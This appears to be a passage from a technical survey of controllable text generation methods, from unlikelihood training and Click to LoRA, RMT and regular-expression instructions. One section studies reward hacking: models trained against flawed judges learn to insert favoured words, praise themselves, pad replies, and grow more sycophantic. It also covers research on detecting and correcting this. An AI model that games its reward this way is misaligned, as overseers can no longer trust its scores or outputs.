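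Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the unlikelihood term in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to reduce repetition. When their model always chose the most probable token, 43% of the word sequences they counted were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their avoidance list contained the words already in the text, except the correct next word. A second version penalized phrases that the model had repeated in its own output and needed fewer than 1,500 training updates. DisCup instead fills its avoidance list with the candidates that the discriminator scores lowest.

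Zhang and Song tested DisCup on GPT-2 Large, with a smaller GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews as the discriminator. The systems continued openings from web pages, and a separate classifier judged the sentiment. These are the results for positive sentiment:

| Method | Positive texts, neutral prompts | Positive texts, negative prompts | Texts with film vocabulary | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
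| Ordinary soft prompt | 78.1% | 40.9% | 69.6% | 38 |
| DisCup, likelihood term only | 91.6% | 49.9% | 3.9% | 44 |
| DisCup, both terms | 95.0% | 65.0% | 3.2% | 49 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 3.5% | 61 |
| The discriminator reweighting each token | 96.9% | 56.0% | 1.8% | 229 |

The unlikelihood term helped most when the opening opposed the target. DisCup also lowered the average toxicity score to 0.064, compared with 0.086 for DExperts. Five human raters rated DisCup 7.8 out of 10 for matching the requested sentiment and DExperts 5.8, though they saw only 20 openings.

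The fluency comparison is less reliable. DisCup drew each token from the 10 most likely, while the reweighting system drew from the 70 most likely. When Zhang and Song let DisCup draw from 50, its perplexity rose to 92.5, above that of DExperts, while control fell only to 92.7%. Once the discriminator exists, training needs no labelled texts, and 1,000 unlabelled web texts were enough for a competitive result.

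### Click: comparing whole texts

DisCup judges one candidate token at a time. Click, the method of Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *CLICK*, works on the probability of complete continuations. The model first writes 20 continuations of each prompt, and a classifier labels each one as wanted or unwanted. The program then pairs unwanted continuations with wanted ones and trains the model on this loss for each pair:

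loss = max(0, γ + ln P(unwanted) − ln P(wanted))

Suppose the model assigns these log-probabilities to continuations of "The food was": "good value for money" −7, "cold and greasy" −8, "delicious and fresh" −10, and "served with real warmth" −14. Click pairs the unwanted text, "cold and greasy", with "delicious and fresh", the most probable of the wanted texts that are less probable than the unwanted one. With γ = 15, the loss is 15 − 8 + 10 = 17. It reaches zero when "delicious and fresh" is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as likely as "cold and greasy".

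Click's contrastive loss depends only on the total likelihood of each text, so the model can make "cold" and "greasy" less likely without making "and" less likely. Unlikelihood training on the same bad text would penalize all three words. Click also uses an ordinary language-modelling loss on wanted texts to preserve fluency.

The pairing rule is meant to keep the model from learning to prefer very improbable texts, which are often badly written. In the positive-sentiment test, random pairing raised perplexity from 57 to 82 and slightly weakened control. Zheng and colleagues also reduce the classifier's output to yes or no, because its exact scores are unreliable and a generator trained on them would learn more of its biases.

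Click was tested for detoxification on BlenderBot, a dialogue model with 365 million parameters, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies. The chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 was 45.0% after fine-tuning on safe conversations, 30.3% with DExperts, 18.7% with GeDi and 8.4% with Click. On GPT-2 Large, Click turned 85.8% of negative openings into positive texts. In both tests, the classifier that labelled the training data also judged the results, which favours Click. Human raters confirmed the direction of the sentiment result but not its size. They found Click's text more positive than DExperts' text in 46% of comparisons and less positive in 20%, with no real difference in fluency.

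### Director: a classifier inside the generator

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, kept the discriminator during generation but built it into the generator. Director places a second matrix beside the one that turns the final activation into logits. A sigmoid function converts each of the second matrix's outputs into a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the text is acceptable if that token comes next. A single run therefore yields both the base probabilities and the scores, for the whole vocabulary, and the program combines them by the usual rule:

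P(token) ∝ P(token from the language model) × P(acceptable)^γ

Training alternates between ordinary text, which trains the first matrix, and labelled text, which trains the second. Training on either kind of text also adjusts the layers below. A labelled text contains only one next token at each position, so the second matrix's outputs for all other tokens get no training signal there. One variant pulls those outputs towards 0.5, a neutral score.

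Arora and colleagues had a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot reply to toxic comments from Wikipedia. A separately trained classifier rated 60.7% of the base model's replies as safe, 62.8% with FUDGE, 90.3% with Director and 93.3% with the Director variant. Human raters judged 107 of 150 Director replies safe, compared with 54 from the base model. In ordinary conversation, the replies' similarity to human ones hardly changed. Each reply took 0.23 seconds with the base model, 1.99 with FUDGE and 0.32 with Director. The same design raised the share of replies that didn't contradict the conversation from 77.0% to 92.1%.

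Training the second matrix with everything else frozen brought safety to just 77.5%, apparently because a single layer can't extract enough information about safety from the base model's final activations. Director therefore has to change the base model, and Arora and colleagues sometimes saw a small rise in perplexity as a result.

### Quark: training on sorted outputs

Quark, from Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, accepts any function that scores a finished text. It repeats a cycle:

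1. The model writes continuations, and the reward function scores them.
2. The program sorts all the texts collected so far by score, divides them into equal groups (five for toxicity and sentiment) and assigns each group a code.
3. The model trains on texts from every group, each with its group's code in front. A penalty keeps its next-token probabilities close to those of the original model.
4. The model writes new texts under the code of the best group, and these join the collection.

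After training, users always supply the best group's code. Unlike CTRL's codes, which named the sources of existing texts, these codes rank the model's own output. The poorer groups are also useful for training. When Lu and colleagues trained on the best group alone, the chance of toxic text fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but Distinct-2 dropped from 0.79 to 0.43 and perplexity rose from 13 to 22.

On GPT-2 Large, Quark reduced the chance that at least one of 25 generated texts was toxic from 52.0% to 3.5%. The figure was 12.8% for DExperts and 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, provided both the reward and the toxicity scores used to measure the results. Human raters saw a much smaller difference between Quark and DExperts, judging Quark's text less toxic in 14% of comparisons and more toxic in 10%.

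The reported perplexities, 12 for Quark and 32 for DExperts, probably aren't comparable. Lu and colleagues copied the DExperts figure from the original DExperts experiments, in which unmodified GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 25. In their own experiments, the same model had a perplexity of 11.

On sentiment, Quark turned 46.6% of negative openings positive, compared with 65.0% for DisCup and 85.8% for Click. The same classifier scored all three methods, and only DisCup had not trained on its judgements.

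### Why reward training leads back to Bayes' rule

PPO and similar algorithms train a model to earn a high average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that reward alone is a poor goal for a language model. If one text has the highest reward, the best strategy is to write only that text. This happens even with a perfect reward function, because the average reward doesn't depend on how varied the texts are.

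The usual remedy is a penalty for departing from the base model. Let P be the base model's distribution over texts, Q the trained model's and r(text) the reward. The departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(text) ln [Q(text) / P(text)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximizes

J(Q) = Σ Q(text) r(text) − β D(Q‖P)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

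J(Q) = −β Σ Q(text) ln [Q(text) / (P(text) exp(r(text) / β))]

Now define a new distribution Q* by

Q*(text) = P(text) exp(r(text) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting Q* into the previous line leaves

J(Q) = β ln Z − β D(Q‖Q*)

The first term doesn't depend on Q, and the second is never positive. J is therefore highest when Q equals Q*.

If the reward is ln P(a | text), the logarithm of the discriminator's score, and β = 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm:

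Q*(text) = P(text) × P(a | text) / P(a) = P(text | a)

This is the Bayes posterior, the distribution that rejection sampling produces. Reward training, which changes the model's weights, and token reweighting, which changes each step of generation, can therefore target the same distribution. Setting β = 1/ω is equivalent to raising the score of the whole text to the power ω, so β = 1/2 squares it.

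The four-word example confirms the result if each word counts as a complete text. With β = 1, the unchanged base model has J = −0.94. A model that always writes "delicious" gets the best reward, but its penalty is ln(1 / 0.10) = 2.30, so its J is −2.35. The Bayes posterior, which gives "good" a probability of 0.50 and "delicious" 0.17, has J = −0.61, the highest possible value.

### From discriminators to reward functions

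By 2025, reward-based training had largely absorbed these methods. Researchers now start from an instruction-tuned model and train it on many requests, with the desired attributes written in the prompt. One training run can then cover many attributes, which avoids much of the computation needed for DisCup's or Quark's separate runs.

Hard constraints suit this approach because a program can check them and supply the reward. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) added constraints such as a word count or a required keyword to ordinary requests, with several in one prompt. They used GRPO, an algorithm that generates a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Training Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in this way raised its score on IFEval, a common test of such constraints, from 81.1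 to 92.2. Its score on IFBench, which uses 58 types of constraint that weren't in the training data, rose from 25.5 to 44.6. The training therefore helped with new constraints too, though the model still failed most of them.

Soft attributes need a classifier or a language model as the judge. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a language model to judge everything else, including style. *STAIF* (2026) uses preference training for soft constraints and rewards from a program for hard ones. Preference training shows the model pairs of better and worse answers, much as Click does.

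Two other systems apply rewards to style. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a reward that weights similarity to an author's style at 0.6, content at 0.3 and completeness at 0.1. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) uses PPO to train a model to rewrite text at four levels of readability or with graded sentiment. In the second system, the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning copied surface features of the examples but did not reliably reach the requested level, whereas rewards trained the model directly on the measure of style.

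### When a generator exploits its discriminator

Training a generator to raise a discriminator's score can lead it to exploit the discriminator's mistakes, which is called *reward hacking*. The formula for Q* shows how the penalty limits this. Suppose that a classifier gives 0.99 to a text that repeats "amazing" ten times and 0.90 to a sensible positive review, and that the review is a million times as likely as the repetitive text under the base model. At β = 1, the review is still about 900,000 times as likely under Q*. At β = 0.005, the small difference in score multiplies the repetitive text's relative probability by about 190 million, making it more likely than the review.

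Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward hacking by planting known flaws in a language-model judge. The judge added 0.5 to the reward when an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and tracked the reward with and without the bonus. The model learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight settings. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the favoured words at about step 116 and self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words had often appeared in good answers, so rewarding good answers reinforced them too, while self-praise had appeared more often in bad answers. Training with a judge without the planted flaw raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3, but training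 with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 23.7.

Accidental flaws lead to similar behaviour. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier turns and offer several replies in brackets. A reward for suitable length led to other tricks. All these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that took no part in training. Strong judges have weaknesses too. *RLAR* (2026) found that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than those of models trained partly on rules.

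A program that checks a hard constraint checks only that constraint, not the rest of the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Their trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the recipe. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 during the training that improved constraint following. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward for overall quality.

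*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to a reward that omits one of the two factors in Bayes' rule. A good answer should satisfy the constraint and also be likely given the request alone, but the program rewards only satisfying the constraint. In the paper's experiments, the penalty for diverging from the base model had a weight of just 0.001. At the theoretical optimum, a pass-or-fail reward would still preserve the base model's relative probabilities among passing answers, as rejection sampling does. Real training stops short of that optimum, and with such a weak penalty it barely favors good passing answers over bad ones.

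Adding the answer's likelihood to the reward produced repeated phrases, because a language model assigns high probability to repetition. Yoon and colleagues therefore reward likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it. Each answer is scored by its average log-probability per token, given the request alone. During training, an answer that passes at least one check gets a bonus of 0.1 if its likelihood falls between those two scores. If its likelihood is below that range, it gets only the program's reward, and if it is above, the reward is zero.

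They compared this method, CALIF, with training on the program's reward alone, using five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Another language model rated the quality of the answers.

| Training | IFBench constraints satisfied | Answer quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Program's reward only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF lost more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction but kept the quality of the answers. On broader tests of instruction following, it outperformed the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training with the program's reward alone did so in 14.

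Other methods repair the discriminator. *HARVE* (2026) collects pairs of answers in which a reward model preferred a deceptive answer to a sound one, estimates which directions in the model's activations are associated with these errors, and removes those directions from its output layer. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find exploits and a second to detect them, then uses the second to block suspicious rewards. The exploits also spread beyond their original task, as a model trained only to game coding rewards became 22.5% more sycophantic.

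## Residual and cross-attention modules beside a frozen model

Quark, Click and Director all change the generator's weights, so each new attribute can require another full copy of the model. A developer can avoid this by freezing the base model and training a small network beside it. Each attribute then adds only a small file, and removing the network restores the original model exactly.

The main designs differ in where the module connects to the base model. Bottleneck adapters and LoRA work inside the model's layers, while the Residual Memory Transformer (RMT) processes the control condition separately and corrects the base model's output.

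### Bottleneck adapters

A *bottleneck adapter* is a small network inserted into a layer. It compresses an activation h from d numbers to m numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function σ, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to h:

h′ = h + W_up σ(W_down h + b_down) + b_up

An adapter can change activations in some contexts and do nothing in others. For example, let d = 2 and m = 1, with no b terms. Let W_down be (1, −1), let W_up be (0.5, 0), and let σ replace negative numbers with zero. The activation (3, 1) compresses to 2, and the adapter changes the activation to (4, 1). The activation (1, 3) compresses to −2, which σ turns into 0, so the adapter leaves the activation unchanged.

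Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, worked with BERT, a network that classifies text rather than writing it. They put two adapters in every layer, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. The adapters' weights started near zero, so the network at first behaved almost exactly like the original. Training could fail when the starting weights were too large. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, BERT scored 80.0 on average with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning, although adapter training updated only 3.6% as many parameters per task. Fine-tuning BERT for nine tasks requires nine copies of it, while one BERT with nine sets of adapters takes up 1.3 times the space of a single copy.

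### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, corrects a weight matrix instead of an activation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replace the ordinary product W₀x with

y = W₀x + (α / r) B A x

The matrix W₀ stays frozen. A compresses the input x to r numbers, B expands them, and the constant α sets the size of the correction. B starts at zero, so the module has no effect until training changes B.

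Unlike the adapter, LoRA has no nonlinear function between its two matrices. With the numbers from the miniature example, LoRA would add 1 to the first number for the input (3, 1) and subtract 1 for (1, 3). This makes LoRA less selective, but it also means that BA is a single matrix of the same shape as W₀, so a program can compute W = W₀ + (α / r)BA once before generation starts and use W from then on.

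These are the numbers of trainable parameters in one layer of GPT-2 Large, where d is 1,280:

| What the developer trains | Calculation | Parameters | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight matrices | 12 × 1,280² | 19,660,800 | 100% |
| Two bottleneck adapters, m = 64 | 2 × (2 × 64 × 1,280 + 1,280 + 64) | 330,368 | 1.7% |
| LoRA on two attention matrices, r = 8 | 2 × 8 × (1,280 + 1,280) | 40,960 | 0.2% |

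Merging the matrices also means that LoRA adds no delay when the model runs. A graphics processor is fast because it does many calculations at once, but an adapter's calculations can't start until the previous part of the layer has finished. Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 Medium on a single text of 128 tokens. One pass took 19.8 milliseconds with merged LoRA and 23.9 or 25.8 with two kinds of adapter, an increase of 21% or 30%. With 32 longer texts at once, the increase was only 2% to 3%.

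On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Hu and colleagues found that r could be as low as 1 or 2, even though GPT-3's activations have 12,288 numbers.

If a service that offers several attributes merges a module for formal text into the model, every request in the same batch gets formal text. To produce formal and friendly replies in the same batch, the service has to keep the modules separate and accept some delay.

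*Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* applies this technique to sentiment, using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory during training. Each training text began with a label naming its sentiment, so a single module learned to write both positive and negative text. On average over three collections of reviews, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters produced the requested sentiment 61.5% of the time without a module and 91.5% of the time with a module trained on Yelp reviews.

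The same module helped much more when the model was given less of the opening text. Control success rose from 53.4% to 85.8% when the model continued from the first few words of an image caption, but only from 51.6% to 71.3% when it continued from the whole caption. A complete, neutral sentence probably leaves less room for a strong sentiment.

### How RMT produces a token

An adapter or a LoRA module has no input of its own for the control condition, which must be either fixed in training or written in the prompt. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Text Generation with Residual Memory Transformer*, gave their module a separate input. A condition might be "include *circle*, *sit* and *talk* in a sentence of 17 tokens". RMT then produces each token in four steps:

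1. The frozen base model reads the text so far, without the condition, and produces its final activations and its scores for the next token.
2. RMT's encoder turns the condition into a series of vectors.
3. RMT's decoder works through the text so far in a few blocks. Each block attends to the text itself, then to the base model's final activations, and then to the encoded condition.
4. The program adds the decoder's scores to the base model's and chooses a token.

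The attention to the condition in step 3 is *cross-attention*. The decoder's vector at the current position supplies a query q, and each vector of the encoded condition supplies a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The output is a weighted sum of the values:

output = Σ wᵢ vᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Suppose that the text so far contains "sitting in a circle", and that the scaled products q · kᵢ / √d are 2 for "talk" and 0 for the other two words. The weights are then 0.79 for "talk" and about 0.11 for each of the others, so the decoder receives mostly information about the missing word. This layer attends only to the condition, so all of its attention weight stays on the condition's words however long the text becomes.

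The decoder needs only a few blocks because it reuses the base model's activations. When Zhang and colleagues removed the decoder's attention to those activations, the share of required words that appeared in the output fell from 93.8% to 75.1%. Removing its attention to the text lowered the share to 73.2%.

### Adding logits or adding probabilities

Zhang and colleagues give two different accounts of step 4. In words, they describe adding RMT's logits to the base model's, but their equations apply softmax to each set of logits and then add the resulting probabilities. These procedures give very different results.

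Let z be the base model's logits and c the module's. Since exp(zᵢ + cᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) × exp(cᵢ), adding logits multiplies the two weights of each token. Each weight is the token's probability times a constant that is the same for every token, and the constants cancel in the final rescaling:

softmax(z + c)ᵢ = P_base(i) × P_module(i) / Σⱼ P_base(j) × P_module(j)

Adding the probabilities produces numbers that sum to 2. Halving them gives the plain average of the two distributions. For "The food was", with invented numbers for the module:

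| Next token | Base model | Module | Logits added | Probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 30% | 50% | 62.5% | 40% |
| cold | 30% | 2% | 2.5% | 16% |
| served | 30% | 18% | 22.5% | 24% |
| delicious | 10% | 30% | 12.5% | 20% |

When the program adds logits, either model can push a word's probability close to zero. If it averages the probabilities instead, "cold" can't fall below 15%, half its original probability, even if the module gives it zero probability.

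The two procedures also differ when the module has nothing to correct and gives every token the same logit. Adding logits then leaves the base model's distribution unchanged. Averaging probabilities would spread half of the probability evenly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so about half of the generated tokens would be random. To avoid that, the module would have to copy the base model's distribution at every step. Adding logits suits a module that only supplies corrections, so the description in words is probably the accurate one.

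The product has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the module's distribution in place of the discriminator's score. But RMT's outputs don't have to be estimates of anything, because the training loss is computed only on the combined distribution.

### Training without a gradient through the base model

Ordinary training raises the logit of the correct next token and lowers the others, as in the DisCup example. Here, training computes the loss from the combined distribution but changes only the module's logits.

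The program works backwards from these logits through RMT's decoder and encoder, then stops, because the base model has no trainable weights and its logits and activations are fixed inputs to RMT. With an adapter in the first layer, the program would have to trace the adapter's effect back through every later layer, even though those layers are frozen. RMT avoids this work and the memory it needs.

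RMT's weights start with no knowledge of language apart from the word and position vectors that it shares with the base model. Zhang and colleagues therefore pre-trained it on 4 million Wikipedia sentences, which they damaged in one of four ways:

- replacing single tokens with a filler word (half of the sentences)
- deleting tokens
- replacing whole phrases with one filler word each
- moving the beginning of the sentence to the end

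The encoder read the damaged sentence as its control condition, and the decoder, together with the base model, learned to reproduce the original. This is good preparation for writing a sentence around a few required words, which are similar to a sentence with gaps. Pre-training raised the share of required words that appeared in the output from 74.5% to 93.8%. The kind of damage made little difference, since filler words alone gave 92.2%.

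Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the module for a particular kind of control. To train it to include required words, they used a program to pick three to five nouns and verbs from each of about 158,000 sentences. The module learned to write each sentence given those words and the sentence's length. For sentiment, they used DisCup's loss, which combines a discriminator's judgements with an unlikelihood term.

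### Results for words, length and sentiment

The main experiments used GPT-2 Large as the base model. RMT had three encoder blocks and three decoder blocks, with about 16% as many parameters as the base model. Pre-training took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

In each test on required words, the system had to write a sentence using three to five everyday words. CommonGen supplies only the words, while C2Gen adds three sentences of context that the new sentence must follow. Zhang and colleagues compared RMT with prompted models and with Non-Residual Prompting (NRP), an earlier method that uses a second copy of the base model. Three people rated the fluency of 25 texts per system from 1 to 10.

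| System | Required words included, no context | Required words included, with context | Fluency, no context | Fluency, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, prompted | 70.9% | Not in this test | 7.5 | Not in this test |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 90.2% | 82.2% | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| NRP | 93.0% | 81.0% | 7.0 | Not in this test |
| RMT | 93.1% | 91.8% | 6.7 | 6.4 |

RMT kept nearly all its control when there was context, but its texts read worse than ChatGPT's. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the much smaller base model and expect better text from a larger one. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the same GPT-2 scored 7.5 for fluency when it was only prompted. The prompted GPT-2 included far fewer of the required words, so some of RMT's loss of fluency probably comes from forcing words into sentences where they don't fit easily.

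The comparison with ChatGPT favours RMT in other ways. RMT was trained on this task, partly with CommonGen's training data, while ChatGPT was given only a prompt, which also limited it to 15 words. The ChatGPT model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would respond to the same prompt.

RMT controlled length well. When Zhang and colleagues asked for sentences of various lengths, the average error and its standard deviation were both within about one token. RMT included about 94% of the required words at target lengths of 15, 18 and 20 tokens, but perplexity rose from 44 at 20 tokens to 60 at 15. A short limit can also produce broken sentences. Given "circle", "sit" and "talk" and a length of 13 tokens, RMT wrote "The group of people sitting around talking in a circle around them", which has no main verb. At 17 tokens, it wrote a complete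 sentence about a woman talking to a man.

One module handled both positive and negative sentiment, using the condition "The sentiment: positive" or "The sentiment: negative", whereas DisCup needs a separate soft prompt for each. During training, the discriminator evaluated either the base model's 90 most likely tokens or the smallest set of tokens that covered 95% of the probability.

| Method | Positive texts, neutral openings | Positive texts, negative openings | Negative texts, positive openings | Perplexity, positive sentiment |
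|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 64.0% | 61 |
| DisCup | 94.2% | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47 |
| RMT, 90 candidates | 97.6% | 67.2% | 77.2% | 46 |
| RMT, 95% of the probability | 94.5% | 42.6% | 56.4% | 17 |

The wider choice of candidates gave the module more ways to reverse a text's direction, but made the wording less predictable. The perplexities are hard to compare between methods because RMT generated text using only the most likely tokens, while the DExperts texts came from the original DExperts experiments.

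Human raters also found RMT's control stronger, giving it 7.8 out of 10 for matching the requested sentiment, against 6.3 for DisCup and 6.2 for DExperts. DExperts scored slightly higher than RMT on fluency (7.1 to 7.0) and on staying with the topic of the opening (7.4 to 7.2). Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong control causes abrupt turns in the text. With only 20 openings, such small differences could easily be chance.

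RMT added little to generation time. Twenty tokens took 0.88 seconds, a tenth of a second more than with the base model alone. In a revised version of *Controllable Text Generation with Residual Memory Transformer*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) also attached the module to GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion). Three blocks were again enough to get a high share of the required words into the text. However, RMT needs the base model's final activations and logits, so it can't be attached to a model that users reach only through a chat service.

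### Why a prompt's influence fades

An instruction at the start of a prompt tends to lose its influence as more text follows it. Carlsson, Öhman and colleagues (2022) tested this with a prompted GPT-2 Large in *Fine-Grained Controllable Text Generation Using Non-Residual Prompting*. When generating exactly 32 tokens, the model included 72.2% of the required words without context and 57.0% with three sentences of context. Without context, it included almost as many (70.9%) when it wrote only one sentence, so having room for more text barely helped. Carlsson and colleagues conclude that the instruction quickly loses its influence on the model.

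Part of the reason may be that the instruction competes with the text for attention. If every token received equal attention, a ten-token instruction would get half of it after ten tokens of text, but only 2% after 500. Real attention is uneven, and a model can learn to attend to an earlier instruction. But unlike in RMT's cross-attention, the instruction and the text share a single set of weights that must sum to one.

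NRP tackles the problem inside the base model's attention layers. A second copy of the model, the *prompt model*, reads the instruction and produces keys and values for every layer. The frozen base model then makes two calculations for each token:

- The *textual* calculation reads only the text. The program stores its keys and values for later tokens, as in ordinary generation.
- The *non-residual* calculation reads the stored text and also the prompt model's keys and values. It chooses the next token, and the program then discards its keys and values.

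The instruction acts directly on every token, but it affects later steps only through the words the model has chosen. The stored text contains no old instructions, so a user can give one instruction for the first sentence and a different one for the second.

GPT-2 marks each token with its position in the text, and an instruction encoded at positions 1 to 10 may not work well for a token at position 200. NRP therefore adds a trained correction C, which is the same at every position, to all the keys and values of the instruction.

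Training has four phases:

1. The developers copy the base model to create the prompt model.
2. The prompt model learns to make the frozen base model write single sentences with given words and a given length.
3. With the prompt model frozen as well, C learns to make the instructions work after longer contexts.
4. If needed, the developers remove C, fine-tune the prompt model on another task and put C back.

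In the 32-token test, NRP included 98.4% of the required words without context and 96.9% with it. The drop was larger for single sentences, from 93.0% to 81.0%. Zhang and colleagues treat this larger drop as evidence that distance still weakens NRP. But NRP's sentences were also shorter with context, averaging 15.5 words instead of 20.3, which left less room for the five required words. The small drop in the 32-token test suggests that length, rather than distance, explains most of the larger one.

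The same difference in control between short and long contexts is harder to dismiss for prompted GPT-2, which lost 15 points even at a fixed length. For ChatGPT, Zhang and colleagues put the request before the context, so moving it to the end would be a simple remedy to try before training a module.

RMT needs much less computation than NRP. Its module is about a sixth of the size of the base model, whereas NRP needs a full copy. Carlsson and colleagues' final training run for NRP took about 400 hours of processor time, compared with 30 hours for RMT's pre-training. However, the processors differed, and RMT's figure leaves out fine-tuning. Generating 20 tokens took 2.93 seconds with NRP, more than three times as long as with RMT.

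One advantage of NRP, in principle, is that the base model processes the instruction through all its layers and can use everything it learned in training to carry it out. In RMT, only the small module processes the condition, and the base model continues whatever text results.

### Which designs are still used

LoRA is now the standard design of this kind. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of adapting a language model and groups LoRA with adapters and soft prompts as small trained modules. It reports that LoRA matches or exceeds full fine-tuning on many tasks, and cites surveys that list more than 100 variants of such methods.

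Many recent variants keep LoRA's basic formula. *BaLoRA* (2026), a Bayesian version, starts from the same two matrices, one of them initially zero, and the same merging step. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes versions that use even fewer parameters, such as LoRETTA, which breaks the correction into a chain of small three-dimensional arrays.

Bottleneck adapters also remain in use, though *Adapters* (2023), which presents a software library for such modules, counts them among the early methods. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) uses them for language models, and *Adapters Strike Back* (2024) uses them for image recognition. The image version can multiply the adapter's output by an adjustable number before adding it.

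Separate encoders for the control condition, as in RMT and NRP, are much less prominent. They made most sense for models like GPT-2, which were not trained to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model can be given "use these four words in 17 tokens" in its prompt, and a LoRA module can make it follow such instructions more reliably without slowing it down. A separate encoder may still be useful when the condition has to hold over a very long text or change from sentence to sentence.

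## Instructions written like regular expressions

A written prompt is the simplest way to ask for a hard constraint, because it needs no extra module and no access to the model's internals. But the model may not follow the request exactly, and a program can't easily check the output against a request written in ordinary language. In *Toward Unified Controllable Text Generation via Regular Expression Instruction*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems by writing the request in a fixed notation, a method they call Regular Expression Instruction (REI).

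### Two small patterns

A *regular expression* is a pattern that describes a set of texts. Programmers use such patterns to search documents and check what people type into forms. Here is one:

`.*cold.*soup.*`

The dot stands for any character, and the star means "any number of these, including none". The pattern therefore matches every text in which "cold" comes somewhere before "soup". It matches "The cold tomato soup was good" but not "The soup was cold".

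A second pattern offers a choice:

`The food was (good|cold)`

The vertical bar separates the alternatives, so exactly two texts match.

A program can test a text against such a pattern almost instantly. But the pattern fixes the order of the words, so to accept three words in any order it has to list all six orders, and for five words, all 120.

### REI's tags

An REI request stands between the tags `<expression>` and `</expression>`, which resemble the markup of a web page. Zheng and colleagues chose this style to help the model tell instructions from ordinary words. The request can contain four kinds of item:

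- `<mask_0>` stands for free text of any length, like `.*` in a regular expression. Further gaps are `<mask_1>`, `<mask_2>` and so on.
- A required word appears as itself, with a number for its place in the list, as in `waiter(0)`. The matching pattern contains only the word.
- `<options>` encloses a set of alternatives, each inside its own choice tags. It does the same job as the brackets and vertical bar in `(good|cold)`.
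- `<length=8>` asks for eight words. Regular expressions normally count characters, so a program checks this item separately by counting words.

The request can appear anywhere in a longer text, so users can control where the generated text goes. For example, they can place the request between two given sentences to ask for a sentence that links them.

Here is an invented request for an eight-word sentence with two required words:

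`<expression> <mask_0> waiter(0) <mask_1> soup(1) <mask_2> <length=8> </expression>`

A correct answer would be

`<expression> Our_1 waiter(0)_2 brought_3 cold_4 soup(1)_5 to_6 every_7 table_8 </expression>`

The number after each underscore is a *counter* of the words so far. The numbers in brackets keep track of the required words. A program deletes the tags and both sets of numbers, which leaves an ordinary sentence. It then tests the sentence against `.*waiter.*soup.*` and counts its words.

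Counters keep the latest word total in the text, so the model only has to add one at each step and stop at the target, rather than work out each time how many words it has written.

### Two ways of teaching the notation

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned FLAN-T5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model that already followed simple instructions. They used CommonGen, the required-words test from the RMT experiments, and two collections of short stories. The model had to write a missing middle sentence in one collection and choose between two candidates in the other. A program converted the existing examples into REI, taking the order of the required words and the target length from the human-written answer.

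The researchers could reach GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, only through an API. They put eight solved examples with the same structure in the prompt and relied on the model to imitate them, without training it.

Both systems then used rejection sampling, with a limit of 8 retries for GPT-3.5 and 512 samples for FLAN-T5-xl.

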